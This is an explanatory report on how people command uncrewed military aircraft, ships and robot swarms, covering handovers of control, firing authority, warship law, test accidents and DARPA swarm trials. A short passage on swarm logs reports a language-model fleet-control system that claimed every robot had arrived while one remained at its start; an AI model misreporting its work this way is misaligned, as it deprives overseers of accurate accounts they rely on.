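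**Tasking.** Two Furies are on an island airfield, and an F-22 is at a base 500 kilometres away. The general who runs air operations for the regional combatant commander has authority over the mission and orders the three aircraft to keep enemy fighters away from a refuelling tanker for three hours. Planners turn the order into a meeting point, a patrol area, a block of altitudes and limits on the use of weapons. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, expects planners to pass these details to CCAs much as they already do to crewed flights at scattered bases.

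**Launch.** On the island, the commander of the drone squadron is responsible for the aircraft and their ground crew. The crew fuels the Furies, loads the missiles and declares the aircraft fit to fly. A launch operator then has control and can stop the take-off, but does not decide the purpose of the mission.

**Handover.** At the meeting point, the launch operator passes control of the drones to the F-22 pilot, who directs them from a tablet over a data link. The pilot now has tactical control, meaning authority over the drones' movements for this task. The drones' own chain of command keeps command of them, so the pilot cannot move them to another base or change their software. The operator and pilot must make the handover explicit, as two pilots in one cockpit do when they exchange the controls, because otherwise each may believe the other is watching the drones.

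Control may pass from one person to another several more times. Jensen expects "potentially dozens of different people" to deal with the same aircraft in a day, and an F-22 that runs low on fuel could pass its drones to another fighter or to a command centre. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* recommends that command centres direct the aircraft when a mission requires many of them to concentrate on one objective. A pilot nearby has a shorter link and a better sense of the fight, but must also fly a fighter. After an accident, investigators could hold the right person to account only if the system had recorded who had control at each minute.

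Enemy jamming cuts the link to the Furies. A traditional drone would follow a fixed set of approved actions, such as flying home by a known route. Search warns that agents, software that finds its own way of carrying out a task, may not follow a script. Nobody controls the Furies now, and the only human authority over them is the instructions people approved before take-off. In this sortie, they are to stay in the altitude block, hold fire, patrol for ten more minutes and then go home. The commander who approved these instructions is responsible for what they permit, and the pilot has to know them.

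The Air Force says that a human operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". The operator can remain in command while the link is down, but can't control the aircraft. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that connectivity will be poor or absent in most future operations.

**The decision to fire.** The link returns, and a Fury's sensors pick up an aircraft heading for the tanker. The pilot checks that the rules of engagement from higher command allow an attack, then selects the target and approves the shot. She has the authority to fire, and the Air Force says CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons".

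In the same statement, though, General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said the live-fire tests confirmed that a CCA can run the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". The two claims are compatible if the pilot picks the target and the software works out the range, angle and moment of release, which would make the Fury a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definitions. If the pilot's parameters were "any hostile aircraft in this area for the next ten minutes", the software would be selecting the target, and the Fury would be an autonomous weapon system even though a pilot had set the limits. The planners also have to settle whether her approval expires if the link drops again before the missile leaves the aircraft.

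**Recovery.** The pilot hands the Furies to an operator at the landing field, which may not be the one they took off from. The ground crew takes over once the aircraft have stopped, and the pilot and the drone squadron review the flight. When a human wingman makes a mistake, the other pilots question him until they find the cause. In early tests of the mission software, engineers searched the code for the cause, which Jensen thought would not work in a pilots' debrief. He would like to ask a language model what the software did and why. Pilots would still have to check the answer against the recorded data, because a model can give a plausible but wrong explanation.

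### Plays and intent

The pilot in this sortie never steers a Fury. She could delegate in either of two ways.

One way for a pilot to direct uncrewed aircraft is to assign tasks from an agreed set, much as a quarterback in American football calls plays the team already knows. Each play is a named task with details to fill in. For "patrol", the pilot gives a place, an altitude and a duration, and the software works out the turns. Engineers can test each play many times, and a pilot can call one in seconds. As early as 2022, an Air Force general described a pilot telling a drone to "fly formation off me", with the distances and limits set beforehand (The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say*). In a February test, an F-22 pilot ordered tactical manoeuvres, changed waypoints, and assigned patrols and simulated engagements (The Aviationist's *F-22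 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test*, 2026).

The other way is to state an intent. In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, the military strategy scholar Benjamin Jensen and his co-author Kwon (2025) imagine a soldier giving a machine an objective and its wider purpose, along with limitations and preferences. The software would choose how to carry it out and could report the probability of success before it started. Because this requires the person and the machine to share the same points of reference, Jensen and Kwon want the Army to keep a "living inventory" of them as data.

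If an unplanned second tanker arrives 80 kilometres from the first, Furies running the "patrol" play stay where they are until the pilot calls another play. Furies given the intent "keep the tankers safe until three o'clock" might split up to cover both. That could save the second tanker or leave both with too little protection. The pilot may not learn which until later, and she would have to explain the result.

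The October flight was probably closer to calling plays than to stating a purpose. ExecutiveGov reports that the Fury's software turned "high-level directives" into manoeuvres, but a directive can be broad without including a purpose.

Plays don't remove every surprise. On the first live flight of a CCA's mission software, the aircraft only had to hold an altitude and speed inside a defined area. It turned the wrong way, and Search took over and put it on a planned heading. He also describes a patrol area that loses one corner. A human pilot adjusts the route without much thought, while an agent may cut across the corner to cover more ground. Existing procedures treat unexpected behaviour as a fault, but in this case it may be an improvement.

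Search proposes a manual for supervising agents on every type of aircraft. It would rate each task by how hard it is for the software, since an agent trained to support ground troops in a rectangular area may adapt more easily to a different mission than to an area of another shape. Simulators would estimate how reliably the software performs each task, and crews would then assess how closely the day's conditions match those in its training. The rating would also rise when the operator has little time to give commands.

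### Trust and workload

So far, the public evidence on how pilots cope with leading uncrewed aircraft comes mostly from officers' observations. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, told the AFA panel that pilots who first used the control tablet wanted to see every piece of information and direct every detail. After they had seen the software do a task "hundreds of times in the virtual environment", they asked to see less and gave orders as plays, especially when their other tasks became more demanding.

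Helfrich's account is consistent with trust growing through repetition, but it does not show that the pilots trusted the software to the right degree, because people who look at less information will also miss more errors. An experiment could test this by planting faults in some simulated flights and comparing how often experienced and new users catch them. Helfrich did not report the number of pilots, an error rate or workload scores.

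Pilots who lead uncrewed aircraft still have a heavy workload. Matthew Jensen called the mental burden of managing other aircraft in a formation "quite high", though he expects it to fall as the software improves. The US Army has the same problem with its helicopters. Major General Cain Baker, who heads its aviation centre, said in October that pilots should not have to deal with "multiple iPads" and several data feeds (Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*). The stable workload in the Army's simulation is weak evidence that fighter pilots could cope, because none of the soldiers was flying a fighter at high speed.

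The number of drones one person can control (fan-out) depends heavily on what else that person is doing. As a rough guide, a person landing a drone with a joystick can handle one, while a person managing patrols in fixed areas can handle "potentially hundreds". A pilot racing to intercept an enemy might manage one instruction every five minutes. If she leads four drones and instructs them in turn, each waits 20 minutes between instructions and, at 900 kilometres an hour, flies 300 kilometres in that time.

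Pilots who don't command CCAs also have to trust them. Jensen said that in a force of 150 aircraft, everyone has to know that the drones will stay in their own block of altitudes, including on the way home. Emerald Flag is the first chance to test this with CCAs in a larger force. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, said that lessons about trust would matter as much as whether the radios worked.

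### Can a pilot use mission command with a machine?

The progression that Rowland and Hester set out in September 2026 goes well beyond one pilot and a few drones. As Military Times summarises it, soldiers who can supervise several machines go on to coordinate mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed systems, and finally command autonomous formations through mission command. Rowland and Hester were writing about Army brigades, which cannot use large numbers of machines if each one needs a soldier to steer it. The Air Force's tests are around the mixed-team stage. The November formation flight did not reach the last stage, because machines can keep formation without acting on a commander's purpose.

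Mission command relies on a subordinate's judgement. Software can already choose a good way to carry out some tasks, and it may become very good at this. Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi told senators in May that "a robot fighter" would eventually be better than a crewed one, according to NDTV's *US Air Force Warns AI-Powered Robot Fighters Could Surpass Human Pilots*. The lieutenant who left the farm to block the forest track did something harder, since she recognised that her task no longer served its purpose. A machine might learn to do that too, but the published CCA tests have mostly measured whether the aircraft follows the pilot's instructions, not whether it recognises when they no longer serve their purpose.

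It also relies on shared training. Baker recalled flying attack helicopters behind a scout crew that "was not calling me every two seconds" because it knew how to manoeuvre and what he needed. He said the Army had already tested similar behaviours in drones. Machines have an advantage over human crews because a lesson learned by one can go to every copy. They can also be changed quickly. Matthew Jensen hopes to complain about a manoeuvre after one flight and have corrected software the next morning. But a pilot who has spent months learning how her drones behave may then have to relearn part of it, and a bug in the update could spoil software that had been reliable.

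Sceptics of the word "teammate" point out that a machine cannot be held accountable. An uncrewed aircraft can keep a better record of its actions than a human wingman, and officers can withdraw its permissions or replace its software, but the pilot, the commanders who set its limits, and the organisations that built and tested it remain accountable for what it does.

Supporters of autonomy can reply that tightly bounded tasks make such a subordinate unnecessary. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* proposes that commanders match a machine's authority to the risk while keeping all responsibility for the mission. A low-risk order might be to look for the enemy in a defined area or, in a major war where no civilians are present, to find and destroy targets there. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command on Semi-Automatic* similarly holds that a commander will trust AI only within set parameters.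 On this view, the commander does not need to punish the machine because she knows the limits of what it might do and has accepted the risk.

This reply works well for the tanker patrol, which has clear boundaries, lasts three hours and takes place where there are few civilians. It is weaker when the situation inside the boundaries changes. For example, a damaged friendly aircraft with a dead radio might fly through the area, or an airliner might stray into it. The limits would keep the Furies inside the area, but would not help them recognise that they should not attack either aircraft.

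Bounded tasks also fall short of mission command, because the subordinate is not allowed to depart from the task even when the task's purpose requires it. Rowland and Hester's last stage therefore plausibly describes one commander delegating tasks to many machines, but calling it mission command overstates what the commander has delegated.

Search would object that tight limits waste what the Air Force is paying for. He argues that if it will not let agents improvise, it should buy more remotely controlled drones or missiles. But the pilot can limit some of a machine's actions more tightly than others. The F-22 pilot could let a Fury choose any turn and speed inside its altitude block, and keep the choice of target and the decision to fire for herself.

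## Navy squadrons of uncrewed ships

The US Navy groups its uncrewed ships into squadrons with commanders ashore. Several people share the captain's responsibility for navigating the ship, keeping it running and answering for it. They may have to do this for weeks, because an uncrewed ship can stay at sea with a group of crewed ships for that long, whereas a fighter pilot controls an uncrewed jet for only a few hours.

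### Squadrons, divisions and specialists

Squadron 1 grew out of a division that the Navy set up in San Diego in May 2022. It is based at Port Hueneme, California, and operates medium-sized vessels such as Seahawk and Sea Hunter, each about 41 metres long. Squadron 3 followed in May 2024 with 16-foot (5-metre) boats called Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, according to the U.S. Navy's *SURFOR Establishes Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron (USVRON) Three* (2024). Squadron 7, which also has small boats, dates from April 2025. Like Squadron 1, it reports to the captain who heads Surface Development Group One, according to Millar's *Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron 7 Established!* (2026).

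An officer with the rank of commander leads each squadron, as is usual on a destroyer. Lieutenants (equal in rank to army captains) lead most of the divisions below the squadrons. The lieutenant who took over Division 12 in May 2026 had previously been a destroyer's fire control officer (Davidson, 2026, *Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 Holds Assumption of Command Ceremony*). Officers normally wait many more years for a command at sea. Division commanders also have to develop the tactics for using uncrewed vessels with the fleet.

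The Navy created an enlisted specialty, the Robotics Warfare Specialist, in February 2024, more than two years before the Army's first robotics technicians graduated. These sailors operate and maintain the uncrewed vessels and are meant to be the experts on the vessels' navigation software, data systems and AI. The first ones came from other specialties, often from jobs that already involved robots. *Navy introduces new robotics warfare specialist rating* (USNI News, 2024) reported that new recruits would first train as electronics technicians, until the specialty had its own school. The Navy had no matching specialty for officers at the time, but by January 2026 it had created a career path for them, according to *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* (Fletcher, 2026).

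Squadron 1 had 145 sailors in March 2026, according to DVIDS's *USVRON-1 earns second consecutive Unit Tactics Award* (2026). That is about 36 for each of its four prototype vessels. A destroyer needs around 300 but is roughly 60 times as heavy as Seahawk. Many of the squadron's sailors test sensors and software, so the number per vessel should fall once the vessels are no longer experimental.

It will have to improve, because the fleet is growing quickly. The Navy had four small uncrewed boats at the start of 2025 and nearly 400 by the end, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy ramping up sea drone arsenal*. In September 2026 it announced plans to buy 30 medium vessels from three builders, according to Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026).

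### Lending ships to the fleet

The Navy wants a squadron of uncrewed vessels in every fleet (Breaking Defense, *No longer ‘experimental’*, 2026). For now its squadrons in California prepare vessels and lend them out. Seahawk is one such vessel. On 14 April 2026 the Navy transferred it from the organisations that develop and buy equipment to the operational fleet (Eshleman, *Seahawk Unmanned Surface Vessel Transferred to Fleet During Signing Ceremony*, 2026). Five days later, officers of a destroyer squadron aboard the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt trained with Division 13, part of Squadron 1. The Roosevelt's personnel operated Seahawk during the summer's RIMPAC exercise near Hawaii. Seahawk then sailed for the Middle East with the carrier strike group (the carrier and its escorts).

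No carrier group had previously deployed with an uncrewed vessel too large to stow on another ship. The group left San Diego in late September, according to Bloomberg's *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first*, though The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* gives 8 October. Seahawk works inside the group's command-and-control network, so its tasks presumably come from the group's ships, not from California.

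The nearest precedent is the helicopters on a destroyer, which belong to a squadron ashore that sends them to sea with their aircrew and mechanics. Similarly, according to Navy Leaders, staff from the uncrewed-vessel division joined the ships and headquarters they were working with during a 2023 deployment to the western Pacific. One difference is that every helicopter has a pilot aboard who is in charge of it.

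The Navy keeps small boats in the Middle East under Task Force 59. The task force began using 24-foot Corsair boats in late March 2026, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), and one of them picked up the helicopter crew in June. Keeping boats there means the regional commander always has them at hand, though sailors and spare parts still have to come from elsewhere. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could add another headquarters with a say in training and buying.

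Seahawk can steer itself and avoid both collisions and areas its operators have marked as off limits. If its main radio link fails, it can use others, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities*, which draws on a statement by the ship's maker. Sea Hunter travelled autonomously from Hawaii to San Diego, a distance of more than 2,000 nautical miles. Seahawk was unarmed when the Navy received it in 2021. The Navy has not said what the ship carries now, but the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, told an audience in October to "imagine having more guns out there". If the Navy arms the ship, its legal status becomes important.

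### Can a ship without a crew be a warship?

Under Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry the marks of its nationality, have a commissioned officer in command, and have a crew under military discipline. Uncrewed vessels can easily meet the first two conditions. During an exercise in Poland in June, for example, a sailor from Squadron 3 fixed an American flag to one of the 16-foot boats. Whether uncrewed vessels can meet the conditions on command and crew is disputed.

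On the broad reading, a warship's commanding officer and crew can both be somewhere else. The US Navy's legal handbook has stated since 2022 that there is "no requirement" for either to be aboard. The head of the Navy can therefore designate an uncrewed vessel as a warship, according to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022). The United States has not joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea but treats its definition of a warship as binding custom.

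The best argument for the broad reading is the rule's purpose. In 1856 the European powers agreed to abolish privateering, licensing private ships to attack enemy trade. A 1907 treaty then set conditions for turning merchant ships into warships, and Article 29 takes its wording from them. Two Navy lawyers, Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024), argue in *The Warship's Remote Operator* that the conditions were meant to ensure that a state controlled every ship that fought and answered for it. An officer and sailors at consoles in California are under the same orders and discipline as they would be aboard.

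On the strict reading of the text, "manned by a crew" means people aboard. *From technology to law*, an article on the status of sea drones, takes this view, though it accepts that an officer can command from a distance, since neither the law nor the ordinary meaning of "command" requires the officer to be where the ship is. It also rules out software as the commanding officer, because only a person can hold a commission. RSIS (2024), a Singapore research institute, goes further and doubts whether a vessel without a crew is legally a ship, because Article 94 of the same convention requires ships to have crews.

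The strict reading fits the words better, and the people who drafted them certainly had crews aboard in mind. However, *From technology to law* also accepts that a few sailors who only operate the guns would be enough. A ship steered by an officer in California with two gunners aboard would then be a warship, but it would stop being one if the gunners moved to consoles beside the officer, even though the same people would be doing the same work under the same discipline. It is hard to see what purpose this difference serves.

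The broad reading is harder to apply to a ship that steers itself for weeks. Its "crew" might be some sailors who repaired it in port and an operator who occasionally checks a screen. If they count as a crew, a state can make almost any vessel a warship by appointing people to it, which is what defenders of the strict reading fear. The *Newport Manual*, a 2025 restatement of the law of naval warfare, accepts remote crews, but under it the expendable, explosive-laden boats that Ukraine and Russia use count as weapons. Ukraine does not seem to have classified its sea drones as warships.

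Seahawk's legal status affects its immunity. If it lost its engine in another country's coastal waters, the local coast guard might want to tow it into port and inspect it. If Seahawk is a warship, it has sovereign immunity and the coast guard may not board it. A weapon has no such immunity of its own and no right to pass through those waters. Government ships on non-commercial service also have immunity, so Seahawk could keep it without being a warship, provided it is legally a ship. For immunity, RSIS's question of whether the vessel is a ship may therefore matter more than who mans it. An attack on a warship can also count as an armed attack that justifies self-defence. If Seahawk is a warship, a country that sank it with nobody aboard might therefore give the United States a legal ground for using force.

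Only warships may exercise belligerent rights at sea, such as attacking enemy ships, enforcing a blockade, and stopping and searching merchant vessels. Under US doctrine, an uncrewed vessel that will fight must either be a warship itself or be launched from one, in which case it acts as an extension of that ship. A small boat can be launched from a warship, but Seahawk is too large for this and would need its own warship designation. On the strict reading, the United States could still use Seahawk as a weapon, much as a destroyer uses a torpedo, but Seahawk would have no belligerent rights of its own. Even with those rights, it would have difficulty searching a merchant ship because it has nobody aboard to do so.

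Classing the vessels as weapons would also bring restrictions. *From technology to law* proposes, by analogy with the old rules on floating mines, that an armed uncrewed vessel should make itself harmless within an hour of losing contact with its operator. The proposal is not binding, and it would not suit a navy that wants its ships to keep operating when the enemy jams their radios.

Putting a person aboard does not necessarily settle a ship's legal status. Ranger and Mariner, two larger prototypes that crossed the Pacific in 2023, each reportedly had a civilian master on the bridge. The civilian crews were told to observe and to interfere only if absolutely necessary, but news reports described a red button that stopped the ship and gave them manual control. A naval ship under a civilian master is normally an auxiliary, such as a tanker, which has immunity but may not attack. Cheema and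 Sarandinaki point out that the button also makes it harder to argue that the officer ashore is really in command.

### Two accidents off California

On 23 June 2025, during a Navy test off California, a support boat was towing an autonomous boat built by BlackSea. The autonomous boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The Navy stopped the test early and called the Coast Guard and local harbour patrol for help, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. Rescuers pulled out the captain, who declined medical attention.

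In a second test a few weeks later, an autonomous boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another autonomous boat hit it on the starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. One boat came from BlackSea and the other from its rival Saronic. Reuters obtained videos and reported the collision in August.

A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The explanation is plausible, though, because different companies supplied the boats and some of the software that directed them, so one system might register a boat as stopped while the other still has an order for it to speed up. After the collision, the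 Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris said it stood behind its product.

The captain of the support boat commanded that boat but had no control over the engine of the boat it was towing. On a crewed boat, someone aboard could have cut the engine, or at least shouted. With nobody aboard, an operator, a program or both controlled the engine, and the captain had to trust that they had shut it down. The simplest remedy is for somebody to physically disconnect the engine before anyone attaches a towline, and to tell the towing captain that this has been done. The Air Force's handovers between launch operators and pilots follow a similar principle.

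The collision shows a different weakness. While people were busy with the stalled boat's software, the danger came from a boat that still worked. Someone needed the authority to stop every vessel in the area as soon as one failed, and a link fast enough to do it. A collision-avoidance system might also have prevented the crash, but people should not rely on one during a test.

### What a captain did

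In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan while the Fitzgerald's captain was asleep. The officers on watch had not called him, although his orders required it. The Navy still removed him from command, because a captain is responsible for everything the ship and its crew do, even while he sleeps. This can be harsh on officers, but it gives captains a strong reason to train the watch properly.

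The work is divided differently on an uncrewed vessel. In January 2026 officials were still finalising how the Navy would use these vessels, so the right-hand column of the table shows a likely arrangement, not a published rule.

| Task | Crewed warship | Uncrewed vessel on loan to a strike group |
|---|---|---|
| Training sailors and declaring the ship ready | Captain | Squadron and division commanders |
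| Choosing the route | Captain, within the group's orders | Watch officer on the group's staff |
| Steering and avoiding collisions | Officer on the bridge, who must call the captain if in doubt | Software, with a remote operator watching |
| Repairs | Ship's own engineers | Maintainers ashore or on another ship |
| Stopping in an emergency | Whoever has the watch on the bridge | Whoever has a working link |

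Suppose the vessel hits a fishing boat at night. The remote operator saw the contact late because the radar picture was poor. A maintainer had noted the radar fault but judged it minor. The watch officer, unaware of the fault, had sent the vessel through a busy fishing ground. The squadron commander in California had certified the vessel before it sailed. Each of them might have a reasonable excuse.

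The American military separates preparing forces from using them in operations. This applies to crewed ships too, but a destroyer's captain is in both chains of command and knows about both the ship's problems, such as a faulty radar, and local conditions, such as a nearby fishing ground. An uncrewed vessel may have no one in that position. If its strike group is under the regional command for the Middle East and its squadron remains under the Pacific Fleet, the first person with authority over both may be the defence secretary.

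Cheema and Sarandinaki think the law can cope with this, because a state can always appoint somebody as master and hold that person responsible, even for a fully autonomous ship. But a master who cannot see the ship's faults or stop its engine has no real command of it. In 2023 a working group of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, suggested that a human master should always have the means to intervene, and also that one master might be responsible for several uncrewed ships. These suggestions conflict when two ships need help at once, the same problem that limits fan-out for the Army's robots.

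The division commander is the closest thing an uncrewed vessel has to a captain. A lieutenant responsible for one or two medium vessels could go to sea with the strike group, receive the maintenance reports, and have the authority to refuse a route or stop the ship. This would give the lieutenant most of a captain's role without requiring too many officers. It would not work for hundreds of small boats, because one lieutenant could not keep track of each. The Navy could instead make the lieutenant responsible for the boats' condition and the operators' training, and record who controlled each boat at every moment.

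## DARPA's swarm experiments: one commander, a hundred robots

A lieutenant who cannot track hundreds of small boats individually might still direct them in groups. DARPA tested this idea with drones and ground robots from 2017 to 2021 in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. The programme's goal, according to Steinquest's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (2021), was to let infantry units use swarms of more than 250 drones in cities.

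### The final trials

Two American defence companies, Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, built rival systems from cheap commercial machines, mostly small quadcopters and wheeled rovers. In November 2021 they tested them at Fort Campbell, a US Army base in Kentucky and Tennessee, in a mock town about 300 metres across with some 45 buildings. In the scenario, an enemy was developing a biological weapon in the town, and the swarm had to find and secure the most important targets.

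Northrop's operator controlled 174 real machines, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, 2023). Raytheon's operator controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones (C4ISRNET, *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*). The simulated drones appeared on the operator's display and took orders like the real ones.

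Raytheon's figure is hard to match with the most detailed account of its trials, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023). None of the shifts the paper lists matches, and the closest, with 140 real and 50 simulated machines available, had two people in charge. On 16 November a single person began with 91 real machines, later received 30 simulated ones, and then deployed 103 different machines. So the hundred robots in the title were probably not all real, and may not all have been moving at once.

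Neither company reached 250 robots, or even the 200 or more that Janes had reported as the trial's aim. Northrop's team blamed logistics, not its software. Its rovers also could not work out their position precisely enough to drive through doorways, so the swarm mainly scouted, which was less than the scenario required. The trial showed that one person could spread a large swarm over a town and search its buildings from outside, but capturing the town would require much more.

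### Choosing a tactic and a place

Raytheon's "swarm commander" directed the robots from an upstairs room, out of their sight, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town as if it stood on a table. To search a building, the commander pointed at it and chose the tactic "surveil". The software picked suitable drones nearby, some with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. Each drone planned its own route and flew above the rooftops until it reached the building. When its battery ran low, after 10 to 20 minutes, it could fly home while another took its place.

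The commander could also specify particular drones or start a plan the team had prepared beforehand. Each plan had phases, and the commander started each phase by pressing a virtual button.

Northrop's operator drew on a map with a mouse instead. One opening plan deployed every available robot with only nine tactics and fourteen drawn areas, routes and points. Fixed-wing drones scanned the town first, quadcopters followed a minute later, and the rovers set off a minute after that. The software announced each job to the robots, and each robot replied with a bid that took account of its distance, battery and condition. A central program compared the bids and awarded the job.

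A swarm commander directs robots much as a fighter pilot gives an uncrewed jet a play, except that the pilot knows which aircraft will carry it out, while the commander often leaves that choice to software.

Another member of Raytheon's team often told the person in the headset which tactics to use, so "commander" overstates that person's role. Northrop explicitly divided the work among a commander who made the plan, an operator who entered it and an engineer who dealt with faulty robots. An operations officer and eight or nine others placed the machines, recovered them and kept people safe. That makes 12 or 13 people for 174 robots, or about one for every 14, whereas the US Army's robot platoon at Fort Moore had 2.6 people for each robot.

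The comparison makes the swarm look better than it would in combat, because experts ran it, nobody shot at them, and most of its robots only had to look around. But the support staff might shrink further. Another company at Fort Campbell showed a "drone carrier" that could launch, recover and recharge up to 80 drones automatically, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). Taranta and colleagues think the carrier suits a steady flow of drones better than a mass launch, which would crowd the landing pads.

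### Why attention per robot stops being the limit

The fan-out formula assumes that every robot needs its own instructions. Earlier studies cited by Taranta and colleagues put the practical limit at eight to twelve robots per operator. An order to a group takes the same time whatever the group's size, so one operator can control more robots that way.

Suppose eight drones need ten minutes to search a building, and an order takes 30 seconds. If the operator instructs each drone separately, the formula gives 10 ÷ 0.5 + 1, or 21 drones, which is not enough for three buildings. If one order covers a whole building, the same operator can keep searches going in 21 buildings with 168 drones. With sixteen drones per building, the total doubles to 336 while the operator gives the same number of orders.

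This only partly removes the limit, because robots get stuck one at a time. If one in ten of the 168 drones needs 30 seconds of individual help during those ten minutes, the operator spends more than eight minutes on 17 drones and has under two minutes left for orders. With 336 drones, the help alone would take more than ten minutes. The number of robots that a swarm commander can handle therefore depends much more on how often they fail than on how quickly the commander gives orders.

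### Measuring the commander's workload

The workload measurements from Fort Campbell fit this explanation. Raytheon's two commanders each wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. Every five seconds, software turned the readings into a workload score between 0 and 100, counting 60 or more as overload. Over twelve shifts, about 3% of the usable scores (377 of 12,181) reached that level.

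Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm, but the 3% figure is uncertain. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and had worked on the project for four years, so a newly trained soldier might cope much worse. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers did not measure the commanders' visual workload. Instead they used an average value from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. That value stayed the same however many robots were on the display, although one would expect a large swarm to be tiring to watch.

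Overload did not simply rise with the number of robots. The shift with the highest share of overload, over 9%, involved only 26 simulated robots and took place in a hotel conference room on a rainy day. On the shift with 190 machines, the one commander whose workload the team measured never reached overload, though a colleague was sharing the work.

Faults and interruptions did add strain. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on 17 November, while the radio network was failing and the team was trying to restart with 30 simulated robots. On another shift, a commander spent more than three and a half minutes in overload while working out which machines were still active and which needed new batteries.

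One commander felt "red lined" when he could not trust the software to choose the robots. The software treated real and simulated drones alike, so he had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could launch a real drone near the safety crew. At other times the positions on his display were half a minute or more out of date, and he said they were "flying blind".

Launch space was also tight, because DARPA deliberately restricted it to make the teams solve the logistics of a large swarm, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). Robots that took off together blocked one another, and although they tried to sort this out themselves, the commander sometimes had to help free them.

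### Four ways to coordinate a swarm

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst and former Army Ranger, distinguishes four ways the members of a swarm can coordinate. Suppose 24 drones have to search a block of six buildings.

- Under **central control**, one computer assigns every drone to a building and a floor.
- In a **hierarchy**, the computer gives each building to a leader drone, which divides the work among three others.
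- With **consensus**, the drones settle the division among themselves, for example by voting or by holding an auction.
- With **emergent behaviour**, no drone receives an assignment. Each follows simple rules, such as heading for the nearest unsearched window and keeping away from other drones, and the search pattern results from all of them doing so.

| Scheme | Communications needed | Loss of a leader | Predictability | Tracing an order afterwards |
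|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | A link from every drone to the centre | Without the centre, drones finish their job and then wait or go home | High, because the plan names a drone for each floor | Easy, with every assignment in one log |
| Hierarchy | Long links for six leaders, short ones for the rest | One building's search stalls until another drone takes over | High for buildings, lower for floors | Fairly easy, with seven logs to combine |
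| Consensus | Frequent messages between neighbouring drones | No single leader to lose | Medium, because the result depends on which drones could reach each other | Hard, with logs spread over 24 drones |
| Emergent behaviour | Little or none | No leader to lose | Low for any one drone, better for the whole group | Very hard, because there are only rules and flight paths |

Northrop chose central control for two of the reasons in the table. The operator could tell which robots would take a job, and the network was less crowded with messages. But nobody could command the swarm if the central program failed, and nobody could command a robot that the program could not reach. The radio network that carried the program's orders had no central point, because the robots relayed one another's messages. Raytheon's robots depended on a mobile-phone network and lost contact whenever a building stood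 between them and its base station.

A third company, Heron Systems, replaced Northrop's central bidding with auctions among the robots during one exercise. A robot that couldn't reach the operator could then still take on work if it could reach another robot. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes another decentralised method, tried at an OFFSET exercise in Mississippi. The user marks areas that deserve more attention, and each robot continually steers so that the swarm's total time in each place matches those priorities. The swarm should do at least as well as a single robot would.

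Consensus and emergent behaviour are most useful when the enemy jams the link to headquarters, but they leave the poorest record of why a particular drone entered a particular building. Each drone could keep its own log, but the log may be lost if the drone crashes. This matters little for a search, but after an attack it could determine whether anyone can explain a death. A hierarchy is a reasonable compromise, and it would be familiar to soldiers, who already know who takes over when a squad leader is killed or wounded.

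Investigators need to read even a central log carefully. In *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn plain-language orders into plans for twenty simulated robots. Other software then corrected the plans, for instance by removing a second robot from a job that needed only one. In one run, the system reported that all robots had arrived while one was still at its starting point. A revised plan had dropped that robot, so the report matched the revised plan but not the original order. An investigator would need the original order, every correction to it, and the final result.

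### Experiments since OFFSET

OFFSET is five years old, and DARPA's Fort Knox test in October 2026 showed that ground robots now drive themselves better. Other recent experiments have studied the human side, with far fewer robots than at Fort Campbell.

Giving robots goals instead of steering them seems to help even when there are only two. Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto (2025), in *HORUS*, had 20 people use a pair of real robots to find five printed markers in a corridor of offices. Half could send the robots to points on a three-dimensional map, and finished in 8 minutes 42 seconds on average. The other half had only joysticks and a camera view, and took 11 minutes 17 seconds. The map users needed 18 minutes of training instead of seven, but the time they saved would make up for that by about the fifth mission.

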